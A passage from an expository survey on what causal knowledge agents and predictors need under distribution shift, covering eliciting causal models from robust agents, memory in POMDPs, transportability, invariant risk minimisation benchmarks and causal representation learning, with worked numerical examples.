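LearnCID does not recover the tables of the variables that the decision directly affects, which is why the observer needs to have them already. An example shows that no other procedure could always recover them. An agent earns 1 if its decision D matches Y, and D may itself influence Y:

| Influence of D on Y | P(Y=1) after D=1 | P(Y=1) after D=0 | D=1 earns | D=0 earns |
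|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| Weak | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.5 |
| None | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.4 |

D = 1 is better by 0.2 in all three environments. If someone sets Y to a constant, swaps its values, or does either with some probability, the advantage of D = 1 changes by the same amount in all three. The three environments therefore have the same best policy after every local change, and an agent can be perfectly robust without knowing whether its decision affects Y. This is nearly the reverse of the theorem about goals, which recovers the effects of the agent's actions but not how the other variables affect each other.

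The gap narrows in tasks with many steps. Ceriscioli and Mohan model these as partially observable Markov decision processes (POMDPs), in which actions change a state that the agent may only partly observe. The observer considers two consecutive steps and treats the earlier action as an ordinary variable that follows some fixed policy. The tables that LearnCID recovers then include that action's effects on the next state. The observer must still know any effects an action has within the same step.

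This construction keeps only the later step's payoff, so the queried agent has to choose what is best for that step. A far-sighted agent might sacrifice some immediate reward, which would make its answers misleading. The environment's probabilities must also stay the same over time. If the observer studied a farm's irrigation on two days in the rainy season, irrigation would appear to have no effect on soil moisture, although it does in the dry season. The observer can add the date to the state or repeat the procedure at different times of year, but the agent then has to be optimal across those conditions too.

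With several agents, one robust agent can be enough to recover the causal model. The observer gives each of the other agents a fixed policy based on what that agent sees, treats their decisions as ordinary variables, and queries the robust agent. The observer can then use the recovered model to compute the best policy for the others. In AIhub's interview *Causal models for decision systems* (2026), Ceriscioli suggests that a drone could benefit in this way from the training of a rover that works in the same environment.

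Ceriscioli (2026) says that the algorithm in *Eliciting Causal Knowledge from Agents* mainly serves a theoretical purpose and that no scalable version exists yet. In the worst case, the number of switching points to measure grows in proportion to n²bⁿ for n variables with b values each, which is about 400 million for 20 yes-or-no variables. The algorithm also assumes a perfect agent, though Ceriscioli includes agents of limited competence among the settings that future algorithms might cover.

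### When nobody announces the change

An agent that isn't told what has changed has to infer it from experience and then remember it. Yamin and colleagues study an agent that starts each episode in one of several domains, which are versions of the environment with different transition probabilities. The agent sees the state and its goal but not the domain. It chooses actions based only on its goal and its memory, which is whatever it retains of its history.

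They prove that if two domains require different actions at the same state, a near-optimal agent's memory must differ between the domains when it reaches that state. Suppose the state is a fork where the agent should turn left in one domain and right in the other. A good agent reaches the fork at time t with probability at least ρ, each step of delay multiplies a reward's value by γ, and a wrong turn loses at least g. With ρ = 0.9, γᵗ = 0.9 and g = 0.5, an agent that always turned the wrong way would lose at least 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.405. If the agent's total shortfall ε is at most 0.02, it can turn the wrong way at most 0.02/0.405 ≈ 4.9% of the time.

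The agent therefore turns left at least 95.1% of the time in one domain and at most 4.9% of the time in the other. Its goal is the same in both, so the difference must come from its memory. In general,

distance between the two memory distributions ≥ 1 − ε/(ργᵗg) − ε/(ργᵘg)

where t and u are the times at which the agent reaches the fork in the two domains. The distance is the total variation distance, which is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that don't overlap. Here it is at least 1 − 0.049 − 0.049, or about 0.90. Someone who saw only the agent's memory at the fork could then tell two equally likely domains apart about 95% of the time. The bound stays above zero for any shortfall below about 0.20.

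This requires far less than a causal network. A single bit that stands for "left" or "right" would be enough, and domains that call for the same actions can share the same memory even if their transition probabilities are very different.

Yamin and colleagues add two conditions under which an observer could decode the transition probabilities near the agent's current state from its memory:

- There are probe goals that test what happens in the next step. For example, if a goal pays 1 for moving to a certain cell, the value of an action for that goal is the probability that the action leads there.
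- The memory contains enough information to estimate the value of every action for every probe goal, with an error of at most ε_val.

A decoder then exists with an error of at most 2(ε_val + ε_span), where ε_span measures how imperfectly the probe goals cover the distinctions of interest. If ε_val is 0.03 and ε_span is 0.01, the error is at most 0.08.

This result depends mostly on the second condition. Good choices among one-step goals don't reveal any probabilities, but value estimates for these goals are practically the transition probabilities. The memory has to support those estimates even for actions the agent would never take, which good performance alone doesn't guarantee.

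### The fork experiment

Yamin and colleagues illustrated both results with a small grid in which a corridor leads to a fork. The goal is at the end of either the upper or the lower arm, and the agent can see which. In half the conditions, the "up" and "down" actions are swapped. They trained several kinds of network, eight times each, and tested how well a simple classifier could identify the domain from a network's internal state at the fork. They also trained a decoder to predict the next position from that internal state and the action.

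| Agent | Success rate | Domain identified on return visits | Decoder error at the fork | Error without the internal state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No memory | 19% | 50% | 0.28 | 0.28 |
| Sees its last three steps | 88% | 97% | 0.33 | 0.47 |
| Recurrent network, sees positions | 75% | 97% | 0.17 | 0.46 |
| Recurrent network, sees positions and past actions | 78% | 100% | 0.28 | 0.48 |

A network without memory that could see the domain succeeded every time. Without that information, it could have succeeded half the time by picking either arm, but it often ran out of time at the fork before picking one. Yamin and colleagues attribute this to contradictory training signals at the fork. Their theorem implies only that such an agent can't be near-optimal, so it doesn't explain a success rate as low as 19%. Training difficulties probably held back the recurrent networks too, since one that could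 see the domain still succeeded only 78% of the time.

On the first visit to the fork, the classifier did no better than chance for any of these four agents, because nothing in the corridor depends on the domain. So no agent could meet the theorem's standard at that point, which compares it with an agent that takes the correct arm immediately. The classifier could identify the domain only after an agent had entered an arm and come back, which an optimal agent that knew the domain would never need to do. The experiment is therefore better evidence for the general idea than for the exact bound.

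The agent with a three-step window succeeded more often than the recurrent networks, even though its decoder made the most errors. The agent apparently retained enough information to choose an arm, but not a very accurate model of the fork.

### When the state is partly hidden

The sticky-door procedure relied on independent tries. Suppose instead that 60% of doors are unlocked and always open, 40% are locked and never open, and the robot can't see the lock. A first push succeeds with probability 0.6. But over N tries, the door opens either every time or not at all, so "more than k openings" has a 60% chance for every k below N. A perfect agent always prefers that goal to "at most k", and the observer would wrongly conclude that the door opens with probability 1. The agent would make the same choices if 90% of doors were unlocked.

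When part of the state is hidden, the agent's chance of success is generally an average over the hidden states consistent with what it has seen, so we can no longer infer a single transition probability from its choices. *What Capable Agents Must Know* therefore examines what an agent must be able to predict, rather than which hidden states it must represent. A test consists of a sequence of actions and an event that may follow, such as "push twice, and the door opens at least once". The agent bets on whether the event will happen and wins if it is right.

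Regret is related to wrong choices in the same way as for goals about counts. A test is clear if its event has a probability of at least 70% or at most 30%. A wrong bet on a clear test causes a relative regret of at least 0.57. If half the tests are clear and the average regret is 0.04, the agent bets wrongly on at most 0.04/(0.5 × 0.57), or 14%, of the clear tests. A capable agent must therefore be able to predict, at least roughly, what it would observe after various actions.

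This in turn requires memory. A robot facing a closed door should bet that the door will open if it opened a minute ago, and that it won't if it has just failed to open. If the robot's memory is the same in both cases, it bets the same way in both, so its probabilities of being wrong in the two cases add up to 1. Its average regret over the two cases is then at least 0.57/2, or 0.29. If this confusion affects a tenth of its bets, its overall regret is at least 0.029.

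Unlike the result about forks, this one covers any hidden fact that affects what the agent will observe, even if the fact changes during the episode. But the tests prescribe the actions, so the theorem applies to an agent that has to predict well and doesn't directly apply to one that only has to act well.

Such bets don't determine exact probabilities, even if the agent is perfect. *What Capable Agents Must Know* proves this with an environment much like the one with the locks, in which the best bet on every possible test is the same for different shares of unlocked doors. The remedy is once again a comparison with a known chance. The agent chooses between betting on the event and entering a lottery that it wins with probability λ, for K evenly spaced values of λ. The share of lotteries it turns down is an estimate of the event's probability, with a mean squared error of at most

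2 × (average regret) + 1/(4K²)

With ten lotteries, the typical error is at most 0.05 for a perfect agent and at most 0.15 for one with an average regret of 0.01. If the predictions for a limited set of tests linearly determine the predictions for all other tests, an observer can also recover how the predictions change from step to step.

These predictions are level 2 knowledge about the agent's own actions, but they don't identify the hidden mechanism. If a lock and a jammed hinge would lead to the same observations after every sequence of actions, a perfect agent doesn't need to distinguish them. The 2024 theorem could recover hidden variables because its announcements described changes to them. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) does reconstruct an approximate model of a partly hidden environment, from agents that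 may choose their actions at random. According to *What Capable Agents Must Know*, that result requires fully observed goals.

### Planning with a belief about what has changed

*Planning under Distribution Shifts with Causal POMDPs* gives a matching sufficiency result for an agent that faces all three difficulties at once. The agent starts with a causal model of the original environment and a set of possible shifts, each with an initial probability. The model has a separate table for each variable. Each shift σ changes some values of a variable into others, possibly at random.

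The agent keeps a joint belief b(s, σ), which is the probability that the state is s and the shift is σ. After an action and a new observation, it updates the belief as follows:

b′(s′, σ) ∝ O(s′) Σₛ b(s, σ) ∏ᵢ T(vᵢ | paᵢ; σ)

The product is the probability of the new state s′ given the old state, the action and the shift. O(s′) is 1 if s′ fits the observation and 0 otherwise. The agent predicts the next state under each shift, discards the states that contradict what it sees, and rescales the remaining probabilities so they add up to 1. It needs a joint belief over the state and the shift because an observation can be evidence about both. If a rover is moving slowly, for instance, its battery may be low or the ground may have become icy.

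Suppose a step forward succeeds 90% of the time on normal ground and 30% of the time on ice, and the rover initially gives ice a probability of 0.2. If a test step fails, the probability of ice rises to

(0.2 × 0.7) / (0.2 × 0.7 + 0.8 × 0.1) = 0.64

Suppose the direct route is worth 10 on normal ground and −5 on ice, while a detour is worth 4 either way. If p is the probability of ice, the direct route is worth 10 − 15p on average, so the rover should take the detour when p is above 0.4. It should therefore initially favor the direct route and switch to the detour if the test step fails.

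The value of the rover's best choice is the larger of 10 − 15p and 4, so its graph is two straight lines that meet at p = 0.4. *Planning under Distribution Shifts with Causal POMDPs* proves that the value of the best plan always has this form, "piecewise linear and convex", for any finite number of steps. Standard planning algorithms rely on the same property in ordinary POMDPs, so they can still be used when the shift is unknown. They may be slow, though, because the belief has to cover every combination of state and shift.

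The agent also can't always identify the shift, even with unlimited data. If a fair coin starts to land heads 75% of the time, someone may be turning half of the tails into heads, or turning all of the tails into heads and half of the heads into tails. Both shifts produce the same results with this coin, but with a coin that always landed heads, the first would change nothing and the second would make the coin fair.

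The rover could have made this single choice with much less knowledge. The rule "take the detour if the test step fails" leads to the same actions with one bit of memory and no probability tables. The rule is no longer enough if the value of the detour varies, because the best choice then depends on how likely the ice is.

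## Adapting to a limited set of changes

An agent must know the causal network of everything that affects its payoff if it is to cope with every announced change. Most agents face fewer changes. A hospital that borrows a prediction model from another hospital may have older patients and different scanners, but the disease is the same. In such cases, the causal knowledge needed depends on which mechanisms can differ between the two places.

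### Carrying an effect over to a new population

Judea Pearl and Elias Bareinboim introduced transportability theory in 2011 to work out when a conclusion from one population holds in another. They use selection diagrams, which are causal graphs with extra square nodes. An arrow from a square node to a variable means the variable's mechanism may differ between the source population, where the data come from, and the target population, while variables without such an arrow have the same mechanism in both.

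Suppose city A has run a randomised trial of a drug, and city B wants to know what the drug would do there:

| Age | Recovery with the drug | Recovery without it | Share of patients in A | Share of patients in B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 60 | 90% | 80% | 70% | 20% |
| 60 or over | 50% | 20% | 30% | 80% |

In city A, 78% of patients recover with the drug and 62% without it, a difference of 16 percentage points. If the cities differ only in their age distribution, the only square node points to age, and the trial's results for each age group also hold in B. Pearl and Bareinboim's transport formula then reweights them by B's ages:

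P\*(y | do(x)) = Σ_z P(y | do(x), z) P\*(z)

The asterisk marks the target population, and z is age. In city B, recovery would be 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 58% with the drug and 0.2 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.2 = 32% without it. The drug would therefore help more in B, where it would raise recovery by 26 percentage points.

The formula combines level 2 knowledge from city A with a level 1 fact about city B, the ages of its patients. It also requires an assumption about where the cities can differ. Suppose the two groups in the table were "robust" and "frail" instead of age groups, and doctors wrote these labels in each patient's file. If the patients in the two cities were alike but B's doctors called people frail more readily, the table could be the same. But the label doesn't affect recovery, so the drug's effect in B would still be 16 points, and reweighting would wrongly give 26.

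In general, the formula is valid if z blocks every path from the square nodes to Y once we delete the arrows into X. Age blocks them all, but the label doesn't, because it depends on both the patient's condition and the doctors' habits. Among patients with the same label, those in B are healthier on average.

Sometimes the data and the diagram only limit an effect to a range. Park and Lee (2026), in *Generalizing Causal Decision-Making*, use such ranges to help an agent learn which action is best in a new environment. If data from elsewhere imply that one treatment would cure between 30% and 45% of patients and another between 50% and 70%, the agent never needs to try the first. Park and Lee also give a guarantee on the agent's regret that holds if the ranges are correct.

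### Predictors that stay valid

Someone who wants to predict Y can avoid such recalculations by choosing a predictor that remains valid in the new environment. If an intervention changes only variables other than Y, the probability table for Y given its direct causes stays the same. A predictor that uses only those causes can therefore carry over unchanged. Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Do causal predictors generalize better to new domains?*, state the guarantee that follows. Over all possible interventions on the features, however large, no other predictor has a lower worst-case error. This requires that:

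- the features include all the direct causes of Y, and no hidden variable affects both Y and the features
- the mechanism that produces Y is the same in both environments
- the environments differ only by interventions on the features

A guarantee about the worst case can be expensive in milder cases. Kostin, Jalaldoust and colleagues (2026), in *How Useful is Causal Invariance for Domain Adaptation in Finite-Sample Settings?*, illustrate this with a simplified model of a disease Y that has two causes, X₁ and X₂, and two symptoms, X₃ and X₄:

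- Y = X₁ + X₂ + noise
- X₃ = Y + noise
- X₄ = Y + noise

X₁ and X₂ are themselves random, and every source of randomness has variance 1. In the target population, both causes are higher by t on average, and so is the first symptom for any given level of disease. The second symptom responds to the disease as before. The best predictor from the causes is X₁ + X₂. Adding the stable symptom gives (X₁ + X₂ + X₄)/2, and using all four features gives (X₁ + X₂ + X₃ + X₄)/3. Their mean squared errors in the target population are:

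| Shift t | Causes only | Causes and stable symptom | All features |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.33 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.44 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.78 |
| 3 | 1 | 0.5 | 1.33 |
| 6 | 1 | 0.5 | 4.33 |

The predictor that uses all features gives X₃ a weight of one third, so shifting X₃ by t moves its prediction by t/3 and adds t²/9 to its error. It is still more accurate than the causes-only predictor until t reaches about 2.4, which is 1.2 times the standard deviation of X₃ in the source population.

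If only the two causes shifted, the error with all features would stay at 0.33 however large the shift was. A learner would then need no causal knowledge, because it could fit the best predictor to the source data and keep using it.

Causal knowledge can also support better predictors than the causes-only one. A learner that knows which symptom is stable can halve its error by adding that symptom to its predictors. One that also knows the size of the shift can subtract t from X₃ and bring the error back down to 0.33. It can work out t without any diagnoses from the target population. If both causes rise by t on average, Y must rise by 2t, so if X₃ rises by 3t, the extra t must come from the symptom's own mechanism.

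According to Kostin and colleagues, when there are no confounders, the best invariant set contains every feature except the direct effects of Y whose mechanisms change and anything downstream of those effects. The learner therefore needs to know much less than the whole network. It has to know which direct effects of Y can change and what they influence, but not how the causes of Y affect one another. But Kostin and colleagues point out that source data alone can never establish which features will stay reliable in the target population, so this knowledge has to come from somewhere else.

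### Learning what is invariant

One possible substitute is data from several environments, since a relation that has held in all of them may hold in the next. Jonas Peters, Peter Bühlmann and Nicolai Meinshausen based invariant causal prediction on this idea in 2016. The method tests whether each subset of the features has the same relation to Y in all source environments, then keeps only the features that appear in every subset that passes. If the environments vary enough, it finds all the direct causes of Y.

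If the source populations vary too little, the method may find only some of the causes, and that can be worse than ignoring causality. Suppose the source data for the disease come from two populations that differ only in X₁. The subsets that pass are those that contain X₁, so the method keeps only X₁. X₁ is a cause, but a predictor based on it alone misses the shift in X₂, so its error in the target population is 2 + t². This is higher than the error with all features at every value of t.

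Searching through subsets is also impractical for images, because no single pixel causes anything of interest. Martin Arjovsky and colleagues proposed invariant risk minimisation (IRM) for such data in 2019. IRM trains a network to compute features from the raw input, and requires a single classifier on those features to be optimal in every training environment.

Invariant Risk Minimization (IRM) was tested on Colored MNIST, which has become a standard test. The task is to tell whether a handwritten digit is below 5. A quarter of the labels are deliberately wrong, so a classifier that uses only the digit's shape can be right at most 75% of the time. Each digit is also red or green, and the colour matches the label in 90% of cases in one training environment and 80% in the other. A classifier that relies on colour is therefore 85% accurate in training, but only 10% accurate in the test environment,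 where colour matches the label in just 10% of cases. IRM should reject colour because its reliability differs between the two training environments, while shape is equally reliable in both.

In 2021, Elan Rosenfeld and colleagues found cases where this reasoning fails. For linear models, IRM needs more training environments than there are unstable features, because otherwise the instabilities can cancel out. Suppose two instruments, A and B, both measure Y accurately in one environment, but in a second, A reads 1 too high and B reads 2 too high. The combination 2A − B equals Y in both environments, so it looks invariant. In a third environment, where A reads 2 too high and B reads 1 too high, the combination is off by 3. For non-linear models, they constructed predictors that almost satisfy IRM's criterion in training but behave like ordinary predictors in environments that differ enough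 from the training ones.

Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (*In Search of Lost Domain Generalization*, 2020) had already compared IRM and seven other specialised methods with plain training, which minimises the average error on all the training data. They trained 45,900 networks on seven image datasets, hiding one environment at a time for testing and giving every method the same number of attempts to find good settings. Plain training averaged 67.0% accuracy in the hidden environments, compared with 66.0% for IRM and only 67.2% for the best method.

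The results for Colored MNIST depended on how they chose among the networks that each method produced:

| Data used to choose the network | Plain training | IRM |
|---|---|---|
| Held-out cases from the training environments | 52.0% | 51.8% |
| Cases from the test environment | 58.5% | 70.2% |

These figures are averages over three choices of hidden environment. IRM could evidently produce networks that relied less on colour, but accuracy in the training environments was no reason to prefer them, since colour predicts the label better than shape does there. Choosing the right network required information about the test environment. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz conclude that each method makes its own assumption about what stays the same, which nobody can test in advance.

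### Causes against all features on real data

Nastl and Hardt tested the simpler idea of using only causes as predictors on 16 tasks with tabular data about people. The tasks included predicting income, diabetes, voting and deaths in hospital. In each task, there was a real difference between the training and test populations, such as race in the diabetes task.

Nastl and Hardt sorted the features of each task by consulting published research and, for some tasks, a medical practitioner. For diabetes, they considered education and former smoking, among other features, clearly causal. They called others, such as obesity and exercise, "arguably causal", because diabetes can also affect them. They classified high blood pressure and heart disease as effects of diabetes. They then trained a total of about 42,000 models, using many kinds of model on each set of features, and selected the best by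 their accuracy in the training population.

In all 16 tasks, the models that used every feature had the highest accuracy in both the training and the test population, within the margin of error. Models that used the broader set of arguably causal features came next, ahead of those that used only the clearly causal ones. In seven tasks, the models with all features also lost significantly less accuracy between the two populations than the causal models did. Five tasks had features that were clearly effects of the outcome, and adding them to the causes improved accuracy in the test population in all five.

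Nastl and Hardt tested IRM and four similar methods, all designed to find invariant relations, on the eight tasks with enough training populations. None outperformed ordinary models trained on the arguably causal features. Invariant causal prediction found any causes in only one of six tasks.

To check whether a few misclassified features could explain these results, Nastl and Hardt removed and added features one at a time, and also tried 500 random subsets per task. Subsets clearly beat the full set in only one task, predicting whether a student would answer a question correctly. The subsets that did better all left out the skill the question tested, which is almost certainly a cause of the student's result.

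The strict selection of features often left the causal models with very little information. In the hospital mortality task, for example, only five of the 7,491 features counted as clearly causal. In seven of the 16 tasks, the causal models did little more than predict the most common outcome for everyone, so their results there can't show whether causal relations are more stable.

Nastl and Hardt stress that their results don't contradict the theory, and conclude that its assumptions are unlikely to hold in data of this kind. Causal effects themselves often vary from place to place. Nastl and Hardt mention that smaller classes improved teaching results in Tennessee but did much less in California. They also suggest that using all features may succeed because every population is a reweighted version of the others, which would make the best predictor in one the best in all. This is true if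 the weights depend only on the features. A disease becoming more common also reweights the cases, but it can change the best prediction for a given patient.

### Replies and newer results

Machlanski, Riley and colleagues (2025), in *A Shift in Perspective on Causality in Domain Generalization*, re-examined three of the tasks in which the causal models had lagged furthest behind. They checked how much each feature's relation to the outcome changed between the populations. The relation changed most for many of the features labelled causal, including place of birth and race in the income task, and hardly changed for many non-causal features. They infer that either the labels were wrong or hidden variables affected both features and outcome. In either case, the conditions for the causal guarantee did not hold.

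This explains the result but doesn't help someone who has to choose features. Nastl and Hardt consulted the research literature and still chose unstable features. Machlanski and colleagues object that Nastl and Hardt should have checked stability first, but a check on past environments can't establish that a relation will hold in the next one.

Machlanski and colleagues also ran a simulation with the equation y = ax + s·br + noise, where x is the causal feature, r stands for the non-causal ones, and s is 1 in training. The model with all features did better when s was also 1 in the test, and the causal model, which uses only x, did better when s was −1. For example, suppose r is a single feature independent of x, b is 1, and both r and the noise have variance 1. The causal model's mean squared error is then 2 in both tests, while the other model's is 1 when s = 1 and 5 when s = −1. But r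 helps to produce y in this equation, so reversing s changes the mechanism of y itself. The simulation therefore shows the benefit of leaving out an unstable feature, whether or not that feature is a cause.

Salaudeen, Chiou and Koyejo (2024), in *On Domain Generalization Datasets as Proxy Benchmarks for Causal Representation Learning*, derived a condition for a benchmark to be a useful test of causal methods. The misleading correlations must reverse, or at least become much weaker, in the test environment. They recognise such benchmarks by comparing models' accuracy in training with their accuracy in the test environment. On many benchmarks the two rise together, but this strong relationship disappears where the correlations reverse.

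Colored MNIST meets the condition, and one recent method does well on it. Jalaldoust and Bareinboim (2026), in *Abduction—Deduction Entanglement*, assume only that the mechanism producing the label stays the same, and allow a hidden variable to affect both the input and the label. Their example is a system that predicts how people answer moral questions. Suppose people who judge actions by their consequences answer yes to a certain question 90% of the time, and people who follow fixed rules answer yes 20% of the time. If 70% of respondents on one website are of the first kind and the rest are of the second, 69% of the answers are yes. On a website where only 30% are of the first kind, 41% are yes. Invariant prediction can't help here because no part of the question's text predicts the answer equally well on both sites.

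The data from the first site give only the total, 69%, which many combinations of people and habits could produce. Jalaldoust and Bareinboim therefore train a predictor against an adversary, a second program that searches for target populations where the predictor would fail but which could still fit the training data. The predictor learns to minimise its largest error across these populations.

| | Plain training | IRM | Best of 14 earlier methods | Jalaldoust and Bareinboim |
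|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colored MNIST, colour reversed | 10.0% | 10.2% | 10.5% | 76.0% |
| PACS (photos, paintings, cartoons, sketches) | 85.5% | 83.5% | 86.3% | 84.6% |

They chose all settings using only the training environments, so their method succeeded without the help from the test environment that IRM had needed. An accuracy of 76% is about as high as shape alone allows. On PACS, where no misleading correlation reverses as completely, the method was slightly worse than plain training. On OfficeHome, a dataset of everyday objects, it scored 69.3%, against 68.7% for the next best method. Jalaldoust and Bareinboim suggest that the style of a picture in PACS may partly determine its label, which would violate their main assumption. They also prove that their method has the lowest possible worst-case error, but only under conditions on the target environment that nobody can check from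 the training data.

Two other studies used causal structure without discarding every variable that isn't a cause. *Target Conditioned Representation Independence (TCRI)* (2022) presents a training method that was competitive with others on average and better than all of them in the worst environment, which is the kind of advantage the theory predicts. *CAFE* (2026) uses an approximate causal graph as a rough guide for constructing new features from existing ones. On US census data, its models kept 91.4% to 95.2% of their performance when moved from California to Texas or Ohio, or from 2014 to 2018. In two of these three shifts, a method that constructed features from correlations did worse than a model using only the original features. So correlations can mislead on real data too, at least when a program searches for them aggressively.

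Broad training data can also partly substitute for causal knowledge. CLIP, a model trained on pictures and captions from the web, recognises objects in both photographs and drawings. *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* (2024) reports that when CLIP was retrained only on photographs, or only on drawings and other renditions, its performance on the other kind fell to about the level of models trained on ImageNet, a much smaller collection of photographs. CLIP's apparent robustness therefore came largely from training on both kinds of picture.

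A few labelled examples from the new environment can have a similar effect. Kostin and colleagues tested a procedure that trains one predictor for each candidate set of features on source data, then uses labelled target cases to discard the bad predictors. They ran it on the disease example with three degrees of causal knowledge, including none, which meant considering all 16 subsets of the features. For large shifts, the error approached 0.5 in every version, even with only four labelled cases. Causal knowledge helped most at medium shifts, where four cases were too few to identify the bad predictors and the procedure did worse the more candidates it had. With eight cases, the differences were much smaller.

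Their theorems explain this pattern. To distinguish two predictors whose errors differ by Δ, a learner needs a number of labelled cases proportional to 1/Δ. With fewer cases, no method can reliably benefit from knowing that one of the candidates is good. Large shifts produce large differences in error, so a learner can detect them from a few cases. Small differences take many cases to detect, but choosing the wrong predictor then adds little error.

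### Are the benchmarks too easy?

The poor record of causal predictors may mean that people don't need them for the changes they meet in practice, or that the benchmarks don't contain the changes the theory is about. There is good evidence for both explanations, and both could be true.

Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz observe that in six of their seven datasets, the environment changes what the pictures look like but probably not which label a given picture should have. In those datasets, a sufficiently good predictor trained on all the data could be right in every environment, so a causal method has little to add. On Colored MNIST, where the misleading correlation does reverse, the gap between the best method and the rest is more than 65 percentage points. This result fits the theory, but researchers built Colored MNIST to have this reversal, and Nastl and Hardt reasonably ask the theory's supporters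 for real datasets where causal methods win.

The 16 tabular tasks are better evidence about ordinary practice, because their shifts are real differences between groups of people, hospitals and places. For predictions across such shifts, using all the features is the sensible default. This is consistent with the theorem about announced changes, under which only agents that cope with a very wide range of those changes need a causal network. A predictor that does well across a few similar populations may need only level 1.

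The tasks compare predictors that use all features with predictors that use only causes, so they don't measure the value of causal knowledge in general. A causes-only predictor is the right choice for someone who knows the causes, has no idea what else might change, and wants protection against the worst case. In the disease example, a learner with better causal knowledge would have kept the stable symptom.

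The tasks also leave out changes that result from using the predictions. Nastl and Hardt name two cases where causal methods may help: predicting deaths in hospital when the clinical information system changes, and predicting the risk of death for pneumonia patients outside hospital. In one well-known set of hospital records, pneumonia patients with asthma died less often than others because doctors gave them more intensive care. A predictor trained on those records would rate them as low-risk, and would be right as long as doctors ignored it. If doctors used it to decide whom to send home, patients with asthma would lose the care that had kept their death rate low. Similarly, the network that learned to brake when the brake light was on predicted accurately until it started to drive. An agent that acts on its predictions is therefore more likely than a passive predictor to meet the reversals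 that most benchmarks lack.

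## Learned causal representations and their effect on transfer

The theorems and examples so far took the variables as given. A hospital's records have a column for age, but a robot with a camera gets only pixels and has to work out that they depict a cup and a table. Causal representation learning is the attempt to recover such variables, and the causal graph that connects them, from raw data. Bernhard Schölkopf and colleagues set out the programme in 2021, hoping to make causal inference possible on images and other unstructured data and to build systems that cope better with changed conditions.

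### Why observation alone is not enough

Suppose a loose string connects two blocks on a table, so that the second block tends to follow the first. Their positions are

- Z₁ = N₁
- Z₂ = Z₁ + N₂

where N₁ and N₂ are independent normal variables with mean 0 and variance 1. A camera turns each pair of positions into an image by an unknown function f, and different positions always give different images.

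A learner that sees only the images could describe them by Z₁ and Z₂, or by A = Z₂/√2 and B = (2Z₁ − Z₂)/√2. A and B are independent normal variables with variance 1, and together they determine both positions. A model with A and B as its basic variables, and no arrow between them, therefore produces exactly the same images. More generally, Aapo Hyvärinen and Petteri Pajunen showed in 1999 that observations can't identify the variables behind them without further assumptions.

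Interventions can resolve the ambiguity. Suppose the learner also gets images from two altered environments. In the first, the average position of the first block is 1 instead of 0. In the second, someone has cut the string, so Z₂ is a fresh draw with mean 0 and variance 1, whatever Z₁ is. The learner can train a classifier to distinguish altered from original images, and so estimate how much more common each image is in each altered environment. The camera is the same everywhere, so this ratio depends only on the positions. The logarithms of the two ratios are

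r₁ = z₁ − ½

r₂ = z₁²/2 − z₁z₂

If an image is 4.5 times as common in the first altered environment and 55 times as rare in the second, then r₁ = 1.5 and r₂ = −4, so z₁ = 2 and z₂ = 3. The learner has found the positions without labels or knowledge of f, but it needed to know the size of the shift and the variances. Without them, it could find the positions only up to a choice of units.

The second intervention had to cut the string. If it had only raised the average of N₂ by 1, r₂ would be z₂ − z₁ − ½. The learner could then recover z₁ and the distance between the blocks, but it couldn't determine whether the second basic variable is the second block's position or that distance, and if it is the distance, the graph has no arrow.

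Simon Buchholz and colleagues used the same idea in a theorem of 2023. It assumes that:

- the variables follow linear equations with Gaussian noise
- a deterministic function, which need not be linear, turns them into observations, and different values always give different observations
- for every variable, there is an environment in which an intervention cuts that variable off from its causes and changes nothing else

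The data then determine the variables and their graph, except for the order and units of the variables.

### Weaker assumptions and other kinds of data

When the equations needn't be linear, existing theorems typically require two different interventions on each variable. *Block Disentanglement in CRL* (Acartürk, Kulkarni and colleagues, 2026) proves a weaker result for interventions that can affect several variables at once and leave their causes connected. The learner can still recover the intervened variables as a block, meaning that it finds an invertible function of all of them together. This requires the block to include all the causes of its members, and the interventions to be varied enough. For example, a learner that knows z₁ and the distance between the two blocks on the string has recovered both positions jointly, but not separately. It can predict anything that depends on the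 two positions, but not what would happen if someone moved just the second block.

Even this result covers only variables that some intervention affects. According to *What Makes a Representation Good for Single-Cell Perturbation Prediction?* (2026), most theorems assume interventions on all the hidden variables, an assumption that real experiments on cells rarely meet.

Paired samples also provide information. If two images show the same scene before and after a change to one variable, any difference between them must come from that variable or its effects. Pairs with identical background inputs are level 3 data, which are hard to obtain outside a simulator. A weaker kind of pair consists of readings from two sensors that respond to some of the same variables, and a learner can look for the information that the readings share.

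Cheng, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *CausalWAM*, use an expert's actions instead. A robot that stacks blocks must track the blocks but can ignore the tablecloth. Cheng and colleagues proved that if a model fits the demonstrations perfectly, and its actions depend on no more variables than the expert's do, then it bases its actions on an invertible function of the variables the expert used. The proof counts the links between hidden variables and dimensions of the action. Any model that fits must have at least as many links as the expert, so a model with no more than that cannot have extra links to irrelevant variables such as the tablecloth.

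The theorem requires no interventions, but under it a learner recovers only what the expert responds to, not how the variables affect one another. It also assumes that the expert's response to each variable changes enough across situations. If an action depends only on the sum of two positions, for example, a learner could treat the sum as a single variable. Every combination of values must also be possible in the demonstrations. The brake light example would satisfy this condition if the light sometimes came on without a pedestrian present, but a finite dataset with few such cases might still mislead the learner.

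### Tests on a real apparatus

Researchers have mostly tested these methods on synthetic data that satisfy the methods' assumptions. Gamella, Bing and Runge (2025), in *Sanity Checking Causal Representation Learning on a Simple Real-World System*, used a real tunnel with a coloured lamp at one end, a camera at the other and two rotating polarising filters between them. The variables to recover were the brightness of the red, green and blue light and the angles of the two filters. The images contain this information, since an ordinary network trained with labels could predict all five.

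Gamella and colleagues tried one method from each of three families, on real images and on images from a simple simulator of the tunnel:

| Method | Extra information | Score on real data | Score on simulated data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contrastive (Buchholz and colleagues) | an intervention on each variable | 0.285 | 0.891 |
| CITRIS | a time series, with the target of each intervention | 0.092 | 0.120 |

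The contrastive method's score is the mean correlation coefficient (MCC), the average correlation between each learned variable and the true variable paired with it. The score for CITRIS is the average R² between each learned variable and the true variable it should represent. Both scores are 1 for perfect recovery.

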